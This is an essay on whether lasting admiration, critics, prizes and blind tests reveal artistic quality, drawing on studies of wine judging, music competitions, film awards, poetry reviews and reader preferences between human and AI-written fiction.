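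Robson argues that lasting admiration can be trusted because it averages out local distortions. In one study he cites, the order in which musicians played in a competition affected their success, although the organizers had assigned it at random. In another, right-handed people tended to prefer pictures with the main interest on the right. Distortions like these could not easily produce two thousand years of admiration for *Oedipus*. Robson draws no conclusion when a work fails to win lasting admiration, since it may have been lost, or ignored because of its author's sex, race or class.

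Averaging works only if the generations judge with some independence. Suppose that each generation's verdict contains an error of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two generations have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* generations is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.3, twenty generations are worth about three, and no number of generations is worth more than three and a third. Robson concedes that critics defer to their predecessors, but argues that they disagree too often for this to be the whole story, since later generations reject many works that contemporaries praised. That rules out complete deference, but a modest correlation is enough to do most of the damage. Hume's Paris and London are a case in point, because educated readers in both cities had studied the same ancient authors at school.

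### How survival could produce admiration

The literary scholar Barbara Herrnstein Smith argues in *Contingencies of Value* (1988) that a work that lasts helps to form the taste by which later readers judge it. It first lasts because it does something that people at the time want, which may have little to do with art. They copy, quote and imitate it. Later writers learn from it, and later readers learn from those writers what good writing is like, so the work suits their taste. Hume would say that people who feel nothing for Homer have some defect of taste or training. Smith thinks this begs the question, because Homer has no value for many people without a traditional Western education.

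The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu asked who has the power to make a work count as art worth admiring, a power he called consecration. In "The Production of Belief" (1977) he argued that a respected publisher or dealer lends an unknown artist some of their own prestige. That prestige comes from critics, other artists and buyers, who all compete for the same authority. He contrasted Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, whose sales started slowly and kept growing, with a prize-winning novel that sold well at once and then stopped selling. For Bourdieu, the sales of *Godot* showed how a small circle of writers and critics could confer a reputation that schools and the wider public later adopted, whereas Hume might have taken them as a sign of the play's quality.

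John Guillory's *Cultural Capital* (1993) focuses on the role of schools. Guillory points out that one reader's judgment that a poem is great does nothing to preserve it. An institution has to keep putting the poem in front of new readers, and schools do this through the syllabus. Students read what teachers assign for the teachers' own purposes, rather than "the canon", which is an imaginary list. Thomas Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard" suited schools that were teaching standard English to pupils without Latin, because it put familiar classical sentiments into accessible English. Guillory also thinks that many groups are missing from older syllabuses chiefly because few of their members had access to literacy, and less because judges were biased.

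James Cutting's experiments support part of Smith's account. Students came to prefer impressionist paintings they had been shown repeatedly, often without noticing that they had seen them before. However, Robson cites a later study by Aaron Meskin and colleagues in which repeated exposure to paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular painter whom critics despise, made people like them less. Familiarity alone cannot explain what people admire. The result does not fully support Hume either, since the participants grew up in a culture whose taste the canon had already shaped.

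Robson has a better reply to the claim that canonical works survive because, in Smith's words, they "reflect and reinforce establishment ideologies". Most works by privileged people who supported the establishment have disappeared too, so something else must explain why a few lasted. Merit could explain it, but so could luck or usefulness in a classroom.

### A work that no living critic can appreciate

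These accounts make different predictions about a novel whose merits no living critic can perceive. On Hume's view, the novel may still be great if better-practised people could feel something in it that the critics miss. Its reputation should then grow as such people appear and point out its beauties to others. But Hume thinks beauty depends on a fit between a work and the human mind, so a novel that no human could enjoy, even with perfect training, would be neither beautiful nor great.

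Levinson's account has the same limit if ideal critics are human. Within that limit, the novel could have great value today, but nobody would yet have a critic's recommendation as a reason to read it. Under Savile's stricter test, later admiration would not count if it was based on a reading that was unavailable when the novel appeared. The novel might also vanish before anyone found the reading that reveals its merits, and its disappearance would not indicate how good it was.

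Smith would expect the novel to disappear unless it was useful to someone for another reason, such as satisfying curiosity about who or what wrote it. If it stayed in circulation for that reason, it might train readers to admire it, but she would deny that they had discovered a value that was there all along. On Bourdieu's account, the novel's fate would depend on its sponsors, and an ambitious critic might even gain from championing a book that rivals could not understand. For Guillory, the practical question is whether teachers could use it. A book whose merits no teacher can explain would have trouble getting onto a syllabus for those merits, though it might be taught for another purpose.

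If the novel were famous in 2150, Hume's followers would say that readers had finally seen its merits, and Smith's would say that the novel had changed readers' tastes. Its fame alone would fit either explanation. Hume's would have better support if two groups of readers, with different schooling and no knowledge of each other's opinions, both admired the novel for the same passages. Smith's account gives little reason to expect such agreement, unless something else in their two cultures had given them similar tastes.

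## Do critics, prizes and later generations agree?

Studies of wine, music, film and poetry suggest that judges are fairly good at identifying works that deserve attention but much worse at picking the best among them. Luck and publicity also affect which of these works people later admire.

### The same wine three times

A judge who gives the same work different marks on different occasions can't be right every time. This consistency is hard to test with novels because readers remember them, but a taster may not recognize a second glass from the same bottle. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reported four years of such tests. Each year, between 65 and 70 expert judges worked in panels of four, and each panel tasted a series of 30 wines in which three glasses came from one bottle.

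Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for three glasses of the same wine within the range for a single medal. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked, which fits Dunning's remark that people agree about the worst performers but not the best.

If these inconsistencies are mostly noise, a larger panel would average them out, but it would not correct an error that all the judges shared, such as one caused by tired palates after two dozen wines.

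### Paris, 1976

A famous producer's reputation can bias a whole panel. A blind comparison, in which the judges do not know who produced each work, removes this bias. In May 1976 Steven Spurrier, an English wine merchant in Paris, had nine French experts taste Californian and French wines without seeing the labels. Californian wines came first among both the whites and the reds, and the winning red beat some of the most famous names in Bordeaux.

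The result carried weight because the judges had made their careers in French wine, so any bias they had presumably favored the wines that lost. A Californian panel might have reached the same verdict without persuading anyone in France.

Spurrier ranked the wines by their average mark out of 20. Statisticians who later reanalyzed the scores objected that averaging gives the most influence to judges who spread their marks widely. A judge whose marks run from 2 to 18 can outweigh several whose marks run from 11 to 15. One remedy is to turn each judge's marks into a ranking and add up the ranks. The winning red also led the runner-up by only a fraction of a point. If the Paris judges were as inconsistent as Hodgson's, nine judges were too few for so small a lead to show which wine was best.

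The old ranking put the great French wines in a class above anything from California. If that had been true, French experts should have been able to taste the difference. Their failure to do so at the tasting counts against the old ranking, even if luck decided the order of the top few wines.

### A random draw that affected careers

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels is one of the most demanding contests for young pianists. About 85 enter, and 12 reach the final, where two play each evening. The organizers draw the playing order at random before the first round and keep it to the end. The economist Victor Ginsburgh and several colleagues studied the 11 piano competitions held between 1952 and 1991, in which the jury ranked all 12 finalists.

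The draw for playing order affects the finalists' ranking, though it should not. *Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) lists the finalists' places by evening. Of the 66 who played on the first three evenings, 16 (24%) finished in the top four, compared with 28 of the 66 (42%) who played on the last three. The second pianist of an evening also tends to do better than the first.

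Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, suggests a reason. Finalists have a week to learn a concerto composed for the competition, which is also new to the jurors. The jurors may mark more generously as they get used to the piece. They also enter their marks after each evening and can't change them later. Because all the jurors hear the finalists in the same order, they share the resulting error.

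The draw also let researchers test whether rank itself affects a pianist's career. High-ranked pianists usually do well afterwards, but they may simply be better pianists. *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2003) used the playing order to separate the two explanations. Pianists who draw a bad slot are on average as talented as those who draw a good one. If they have worse careers, their lower rank is the likely cause, as long as the slot doesn't affect careers in some other way.

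Ginsburgh measured later success by whether the pianists appeared in three catalogues of recordings and by ratings from 12 music critics, with a maximum total of 48 points. In a simple comparison, each higher place in the ranking went with about 1.5 more points from the critics. When he used only the part of the ranking that the draw and the pianist's sex could explain, the figure rose to about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.7.

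That increase is odd, because removing the effect of talent should have lowered the figure if the jury had ranked the finalists by talent. The simple comparison would have included some of that effect in the effect of rank. The jury's order may have contained little information about talent, or the increase may be due to chance, since the estimate is imprecise. Using the pianist's sex could also have inflated the figure, because women may have had worse careers for reasons unrelated to their rank.

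Ginsburgh and Weyers go further and say that the finalists "seem to be randomly ranked", which is more than the evidence shows. An unlucky slot lowered a pianist's chances considerably, but talent may still have affected the result, and the researchers had no independent measure of it. The order of appearance had a much weaker effect in the competition's violin contests. *Expert Judgment vs. Public Opinion*, which starts from the Brussels findings, concludes that experts still judge the quality of cultural work better than the general public does.

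### Do prizewinners last?

Ginsburgh and Weyers compared prizes with later opinion using the winners and nominees for the best-picture Oscar at 66 ceremonies between 1929 and 1995. They counted how often each film appeared on 15 lists of the hundred best films, compiled mainly in the late 1990s. The winners appeared on an average of 3.9 lists, and the most-listed film of each year on an average of 8.1. Fifteen winners appeared on none of the lists.

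Some of the Academy's choices now look strange. *Gigi* won Best Picture at the 1959 ceremony but appears on only one of the 15 lists. *Vertigo*, from the same year, received no Best Picture nomination but appears on all 15. *The Greatest Show on Earth* won in 1953 and appears on none, while *Singin' in the Rain*, which also received no Best Picture nomination, appears on 14.

Ginsburgh and Weyers conclude that winners are often no better than the other nominees, because in 31 of the 66 years at least one losing nominee ended up on more lists than the winner. But this comparison is unfair to the Academy, because it compares the winner with the best of at least four other films. A jury that picked at random from five nominees would choose the one that ended up on the most lists only a fifth of the time.

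Ginsburgh had earlier made a similar comparison for the Booker Prize. For the winners and shortlisted novels from 1969 to 1981, he counted the editions published between 11 and 20 years after the prize and still on sale in 2002. The two prizes can be compared with a random draw.

| | Best-picture Oscar | Booker Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Years compared | 66 | 13 |
| Winner did best outright | 26 | 3 |
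| Winner tied for best | 9 | 2 |
| A losing nominee did better | 31 | 8 |
| Outright wins to expect from a draw by lot | 13 at most | 3 at most |

The Academy picked the film with the best later reputation at least twice as often as a random draw would have. The Booker judges picked the most reissued book about as often as a random draw would have. Yet their winners averaged 4.1 later editions in Ginsburgh's data, against 2.7 for the other shortlisted novels. With so few books, that gap is only about two standard errors. It may also reflect the prize itself, because publishers usually announce a Booker win on the cover. In 2003 Ginsburgh assumed that buyers would forget the prize after ten years, but he and Weyers later acknowledged that the covers remind them.

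Nominations agree with the lists more often than wins do. The most-listed film of the year was among the nominees in 41 of the 66 years. Ginsburgh and Weyers put the number of films produced at 200 a year or more, so five nominees drawn at random would include the most-listed film at most once in 40 years, on average. The Academy's members were therefore good at finding the year's strongest films but less good at choosing among them.

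How much this agreement means depends on whether the later lists are independent of the prizes. Ginsburgh saw no particular reason for critics in the 1990s to be swayed by decisions made 20 to 50 years earlier. Bourdieu's account of prestige offers one, because an Oscar helps keep a film in circulation, which makes later critics more likely to have seen it. The 15 lists also come mostly from American and British magazines, critics and readers, who may share tastes that other audiences don't. Films from the early 1990s had faced the test of time for less than ten years.

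Awards were also correlated with commercial success. Among the 368 films from 1950 to 1980 for which Ginsburgh had rental income figures, Oscar winners earned about 2.3 times as much as films without a nomination, after he adjusted for their later reputation. Films on all three of the study's best-film lists earned about 1.5 times as much as unlisted films. He could not tell how much of the winners' income came after the ceremony, so winning may have increased ticket sales, or voters may have liked the same films as the public.

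Other prizes did worse than the Oscars. About a quarter of the Oscar best-picture winners from those years are on all three lists, compared with 6 of 65 Golden Globe winners and 4 of 29 winners chosen by the New York film critics. The last figure is surprising if one expects critics to predict later opinion better than the film industry does.

Ginsburgh and Weyers would like juries to name about five winners without ranking them. The 2019 Booker judges came close to this when they split the prize. By contrast, W. H. Auden refused to choose any winner in 1950 or 1955 when he judged a competition for young American poets.

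### Which poems got noticed

Literary journals select more roughly than prizes do, by choosing which books to review at all. In *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers (2016) asked whether the words in a volume of poetry could predict that choice. They collected 360 volumes that 14 selective British and American periodicals had reviewed and 360 others drawn at random from a large digital library, excluding authors already in the first group. Most of the volumes date from 1820 to 1919. A volume counted as reviewed even if the review was hostile.

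Their statistical model saw only how often each volume used each of 3,200 common words. It gave every word a positive or negative weight and turned the weighted total into a probability:

*P*(reviewed) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *f* is the frequency of a word in the volume, *w* is the word's weight, and *b* is a constant. A model can always find patterns in its training examples, so Underwood and Sellers trained 636 versions, each without one author's work, and used each version to make predictions only about that author.

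The model placed 79.2% of the volumes in the right group. Graduate students and professors who specialized in the period were right 64% of the time when they guessed from single pages, although they knew the dates and were told after each guess whether it was correct. The comparison favours the model, which had whole books. Still, the readers' modest success suggests that no obvious flaw set the obscure poems apart.

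Reviewed poems tended to be concrete and rather bleak. Words such as "hollow", "blind" and "blank" raised the predicted chance of a review, while "homes", "kindness" and "valour" lowered it. Many of the volumes with the lowest predicted chance were religious or patriotic verse that celebrated shared feelings.

Underwood and Sellers had expected such standards to change quickly, because literary histories describe several revolutions in poetry between Wordsworth and T. S. Eliot. They found very little change. When they trained the model on only 25 years of poems, it still correctly classified an average of 76.8% of the whole century's volumes. The same preferences distinguished Byron from his obscure contemporaries in 1821 and Eliot from his in 1917. Only the years before 1840 were noticeably harder to predict.

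Some of the model's success comes from how the samples were built. American libraries supplied most of the random volumes, so the obscure poets were disproportionately American and probably more obscure than a random British poet. The model was right about 83.5% of American and Canadian writers but only 74.7% of British and Irish ones. The writers' sex did not distort the results in this way. Women made up about a quarter of both groups, and the model predicted their reception as accurately as men's.

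Such stable standards could mean that readers in different generations respond to the same real qualities, as Hume would expect. But they also make it less likely that each generation judges independently, which weakens Robson's case for trusting the average judgment of many generations.

Another finding fits Barbara Herrnstein Smith's view that surviving works train the taste of later readers. Over the century, poems in general came to use more of the words that had distinguished reviewed poems in the past. Poets may have imitated successful predecessors and slightly exaggerated their traits. Underwood and Sellers think the reverse could also be true, with readers forming their standards by contrasting the latest poetry with work that has begun to look embarrassing.

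The study gives little evidence of which poems were good. The reviewers' opinions, where Underwood and Sellers could record them, correlated only weakly with the model's predictions. This kind of research is also new. *Modeling and Predicting Literary Reception* (2022) notes that scholars have studied how books were received much less than genre, date of publication or authors' gender.

### Eight charts for the same songs

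Nobody can rerun history to check whether Byron would have become famous with different early readers. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created a small music market that they could run several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

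Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. The songs appeared in random positions on a grid in the first experiment, but in the second the worlds listed them in order of popularity, which made earlier visitors' choices much harder to ignore.

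In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose alone. Different songs also became popular in different worlds. The researchers measured this by the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Chance would produce some difference, so they also split the people who had chosen alone into two random groups, 1,000 times, and compared the groups. The worlds differed by more than the random groups did, and the gap was larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

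The songs that people liked best when they chose alone rarely did badly in any world, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

These worlds resemble separate groups of readers who don't know each other's opinions, though all the groups came from the same young audience. If the worlds agree about the best and worst songs, that is some evidence that people were responding to the songs themselves. Agreement within a world is much weaker evidence, because the more clearly people could see what others had chosen, the more they agreed with the rest of their own world and the less their world agreed with the other seven. Someone who saw only one world would have seen a clear hit and might have thought its success was inevitable.

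"Quality" in this experiment means only popularity among people who could not see anyone else's choices. If teenagers in 2006 had bad taste in music, their most popular song could still have been poor. Salganik and colleagues point out that social influence was weaker than in ordinary life, because the participants saw no advertising or reviews and could not talk to each other. Real reputations may therefore depend even more on luck.

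*Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested the effect of false popularity information by inverting the chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. If books work the same way, a critic might be able to make a mediocre book popular, and a neglected masterpiece might still recover if enough people come across it.

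### Does exposure improve every painting?

The psychologist James Cutting studied what happens to works that people see repeatedly. He chose 66 pairs of impressionist pictures. The pictures in each pair were by the same artist and similar in style and subject. One picture in each pair had belonged to Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who bought his friends' work and left his collection to the French state. Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the pictures in 980 books.

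Adults tended to prefer the picture in each pair that books had reproduced more often, and neither recognition nor the complexity of the pictures explained this. Children's preferences showed no relation to the number of reproductions. Editors might reproduce better paintings more often, but if those paintings had an appeal that anyone could feel at once, the children should have felt it too. Hume could reply that children lack practice and so are poor judges of painting.

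Cutting's experiment with repeated viewing gives better evidence about cause. As (Roughly) Daily recounts, he showed undergraduates the paintings for two seconds at a time during a lecture course, repeating the less familiar ones more often than the famous ones. By the end of the course, the students no longer showed the usual preference for the famous paintings.

Meskin's team used a similar method to test Thomas Kinkade, whom they considered a bad painter. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that more than 100 students took part. During their classes, one group saw some paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Exposure made students like Kinkade's work less and the work of the Victorian painter John Everett Millais more. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, concluded that quality as well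 as familiarity affects what people like.

In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replied that nobody can generalize from one bad painter to all bad art. People might tire of Kinkade's glowing cottages for reasons that don't apply to other bad paintings. He asked for at least two good painters and two bad ones, all from the same period, with matching results within each pair. Millais died in 1896 and Kinkade was born in 1958, so the original comparison mixed differences in quality with differences in period and style.

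Cutting also denied that he had explained the canon by exposure alone. In his view, exposure helps keep a painting famous, but early collectors, museums and art historians do more to make it famous. He thought quality probably mattered too, but left it out because he did not know how to measure it. He accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art, and added that people can be overexposed to anything.

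Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) ran into the problem of measuring quality when they looked for more bad paintings. In a post for Oxford University Press, they describe considering the painter Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had written about in unflattering terms. Over time they came to like the paintings and began to find some of them smart and funny. They dropped Eloyan from the follow-up because, by their own criteria, people should come to like bad paintings less.

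If researchers remove every bad painting that people come to like more with exposure, the remaining ones will confirm that exposure makes bad art look worse. The first experiment doesn't have this flaw if the team chose Kinkade before seeing the results. In a fair follow-up, researchers would have to choose the bad paintings in advance and keep any that people came to enjoy.

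## What do readers prefer when human and machine writing are compared?

In blind comparisons of short texts, ordinary readers often prefer machine writing to human writing. Trained writers have preferred it less often, but in a 2025 experiment they too tended to prefer the machine's version after researchers trained the model on the books of the author it was imitating. Readers tend to rate a text lower when they think a machine wrote it.

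Listeners mistook a computer's music for Bach's long before ChatGPT. The composer David Cope wrote a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, which took apart a composer's scores and recombined the fragments into new music in the same style. At a concert at the University of Oregon in 1997, a pianist played one piece by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience voted on which was which, and took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's. The vote shows that EMI could pass for Bach once, but it gives little evidence about which of them wrote better music.

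Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran a similar test with poetry in 2024. They showed readers, most of whom knew little about poetry, poems by well-known poets such as Shakespeare, along with ChatGPT's imitations of those poets. The readers correctly judged whether a poem was written by a human or a machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A separate group of readers rated the imitations higher on average. Porter and Machery suspected that when readers found a real poem hard to understand, they mistook it for a machine's nonsense.

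### What an authorship label does

In *Bot or not*, published in Judgment and Decision Making in 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University separately varied who wrote a story and who readers were told wrote it. They used three stories by human writers and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Each participant read one story. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the real author. They could then measure the effect of the text by comparing human and ChatGPT stories under the same label, and the effect of the label by comparing the same story under different labels.

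Readers rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). But they also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, by about 3% for the AI stories. AI stories falsely labeled as human-written therefore received the highest ratings. People who liked AI in general rated stories labeled as AI-written higher than other readers did.

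Accounts of the study disagree about its size. The preprint reports 1,498 participants in the label experiment, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, which describes the published version, reports 1,682. Both give a combined 905 for two further experiments, so the published total should be 2,587. The researchers may have recruited another 184 people before publication or changed their rules for excluding participants, but neither account explains the difference. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* gives a figure of "near-2,000", which matches neither version. Il Foglio also reports that each participant read all six stories, which contradicts the preprint.

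In the two further experiments, each person read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to tell which was which. About 39% got it right in one experiment and 52% in the other. The preprint calls this no better than chance, but 39% is well below chance. If about half of the 905 people took part in each experiment, 39% is more than four standard errors below 50%. Those readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion. People who said they knew AI systems well guessed better, while people who said they knew fiction well did not.

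Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tried to stop readers from rating writing lower when it was labeled as AI-generated. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people over about two years, they kept the text the same and changed only what readers believed about its author (described in Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*).

None of the variations tested reliably removed the penalty for text that readers were told a machine had written. It applied to poems and prose, including stories about aliens, animals and robots. In one experiment with 3,590 people, those who judged the text as art and those who judged its coherence and logic both rated it lower. The penalty also persisted when other participants first read about the impressive abilities of machines, or when the program had a name and a gender. Describing the program as a human writer's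 tool made no difference either, even though some of the stories in that test were award-winning work by people.

Readers who believed a machine had written a text found it less authentic, and this explained their lower ratings better than any other factor measured. Seeming less authentic may not have caused the lower ratings, since a reader who already dislikes a story will probably rate it as less authentic too.

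Earlier research had similar results. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that an AI label lowered a story's ratings whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which readers found identical metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

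Readers' behavior may differ from their ratings. In another study, nearly 700 people read a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. The researchers told some of them that an AI wrote it and let the others believe that Brown did. The AI label lowered the ratings, but people were willing to spend just as much time and money on the story, according to The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025). Readers can express disapproval of AI in a rating without giving up any time or money, which might explain the gap. Curiosity about AI writing might also have offset their lower opinion of the story. With a sample of that size, the study could easily have missed a small drop in spending.

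A novel openly published as a machine's work would be rated lower than the same text without that label. In *Bot or not*, this disadvantage was smaller than the advantage the AI stories gained from their text, but the same can't be assumed for other stories and readers.

### Trained writers and general readers

Even when readers don't know who wrote a text, researchers still have to decide whose preferences to count. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same pairs of texts to two groups of readers. The first was 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, which award the usual top degree in creative writing. The second was 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants.

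For $75 each, the 28 writers also wrote the human texts, which were passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage. Three MFA readers, none of whom had written the passage, and 19 general readers judged each pair for quality. The same numbers of readers judged which passage better captured the author's style.

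The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen examples), making a separate version for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works and cut them into short excerpts for training, leaving out the original passages on which the human imitations were based. Each model wrote one passage, which was paired with three human ones, making 90 pairs in total.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Agreement (κ) | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Agreement (κ) |
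|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| MFA, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. They compare the odds that a reader chose the AI passage with the odds that a reader chose the human one. Every vote for one passage is a vote against the other, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the odds ratio is

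(*p* / (1 − *p*))².

A ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to readers choosing the machine 74% of the time, not eight times as often as the human. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated the same probability. The same formula gives the percentages for the prompted models in the table.

Kappa (κ), a measure of agreement between readers, is 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two general readers picked the same passage only about 55% of the time (κ = 0.08), while two MFA readers did so about 84% of the time (κ = 0.67).

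The trained writers mostly agreed on which AI passages beat their human rivals and which lost. They would have agreed much less if their 58% preference for the machine had come from a slight preference in every pair. So the people best trained to judge the passages jointly rated a good number of the human ones better. General readers favored the machine 70% of the time, with almost no agreement about individual pairs. Their judgments could be unreliable on each pair and still produce a clear average, as the chess engine Crafty's could when it scored champions.

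High agreement also makes the trained writers' preference for the fine-tuned models less certain. Each of the 90 pairs had three MFA readers, which gives 270 judgments of quality. By the formula for averaging the verdicts of generations of critics, three readers whose opinions correlate at 0.67 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent readers, so the 270 judgments are equivalent to about 115 independent ones. The standard error is then 4.6 percentage points, which puts 58% less than two standard errors above an even split. The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs contained only 30 different AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report stronger evidence (*p* = 0.010), but their calculation accounted for each reader judging many pairs and not for readers agreeing about the same pair. The same writers' preference for human work over the prompted models is about eight standard errors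 from an even split by this method, so agreement among readers does not put that result in doubt.

The fine-tuned models also had an advantage in capturing style because they had trained on an author's complete works, while the human imitators worked from 20 excerpts.

The first round may not have been truly blind. Pangram, a program that detects machine writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the more likely Pangram rated a passage to be machine-written, the less often MFA readers chose it. They may have disliked the clichés common in machine writing. Or they may have recognized the passages as machine-written and marked them down for that, in which case the prose had the same effect as an authorship label. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the readers' choices. The penalty largely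 disappeared after fine-tuning, and general readers had never penalized machine-sounding prose.

### Why the studies disagree

In a 2024 study by Chakrabarty, literary experts overwhelmingly preferred human stories, while other researchers found that ordinary readers preferred the machine's. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such results conflict mainly because readers want different things. They reanalysed five sets of blind ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For four of the sets, they report how often readers preferred an AI text to a human one.

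| Human texts | AI texts | Readers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 film synopses by average writers | 61 by a small model, BART-large | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| 5 stories written to one prompt | 60 by 12 models | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| 60 film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 120 by GPT-4 | 6 critics, editors and teachers | 13.1% |
| 12 stories from The New Yorker | 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

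The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. They thought of a reader's opinion of a story as a weighted sum,

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₇*x*₁₇,

where each *x* is a feature of the story and each *w* is the importance that this reader gives it. In practice a simple sum predicted preferences less well than a method that lets features interact. They therefore trained a model of that kind for each reader, which guessed from the differences between two stories which one the reader had scored higher. The features that mattered most to the guesses made up the reader's profile.

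The profiles fell into two groups. Most lay readers were in the first, where sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most. The business students' favourites had long, elaborate sentences but were still easy to read. Most critics and professional writers were in the second group, where variety of theme, rhythm and rhetoric mattered more. The human stories they preferred were less cheerful than the machine stories and less predictable from one sentence to the next. The literature students were split between the two groups.

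Marco and colleagues did not tell the program who was an expert, so they did not build in the split between experts and lay readers. But the two groups had read different stories: no business student judged The New Yorker's fiction, and no critic judged BART-large's. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories that reader judged, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap between the profiles.

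Chakrabarty's later experiment avoids this problem because both groups read the same pairs. With the prompted models, MFA readers chose the AI passage for quality 27% of the time and general readers 57%, so the type of reader makes a large difference. Fine-tuning raised the MFA readers' figure by about 31 percentage points, about the same as the original gap between the two groups, so how a model is trained can evidently matter as much as who is reading.

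Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their results fit that conclusion, but they also fit Hume's view that true judges are rare, which could explain why practised readers agree with one another and differ from the public. The profiles show that the groups use different standards, but showing that neither standard is better would require a different kind of evidence.

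### What a blind preference shows

Readers may choose a text because it is better written or because it is easier to read. Weisberg has said that the AI stories in *Bot or not* were clearer and more direct than the human ones, and that they usually stated their themes, while the human writers let readers infer them. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, said in Il Foglio that language models learn to be a "sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual". Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which encourages this.

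Readers are right to value clarity in a story. But someone paid to read a story once and rate it immediately has little reason to value qualities that emerge only on a second reading. Such ratings are therefore a better guide to the quality of a thriller than to that of a poem by T. S. Eliot.

A preference for the machine may also reflect weak competition. BART-large, a small model that predates ChatGPT, is not a great writer, yet business students preferred its synopses to those of average people. A model can therefore win a majority in a blind comparison without writing especially well. In Chakrabarty's experiment the human writers were talented, and several have since won fellowships or book contracts, but they were imitating famous authors and following a set outline. Readers saw the famous author's own passage beside the two imitations when they judged style, but not when they judged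 quality. The experiment therefore could not show whether anyone preferred GPT-4o's writing to Atwood's own.

Some comparisons have used professionals writing in their own voices. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* describes a test in which Mark Lawrence, a fantasy novelist who has sold more than a million copies of *Prince of Thorns*, and three other established authors each wrote a short story on the same subject, and ChatGPT 5 wrote four more. The 964 people who voted were largely Lawrence's fans, but they did not know which story was his. They rated the AI stories higher on average and ranked one of them first, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author in a blind test*. As a group, they identified the origin of three stories correctly, got three wrong and could not decide about two. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New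 York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones.

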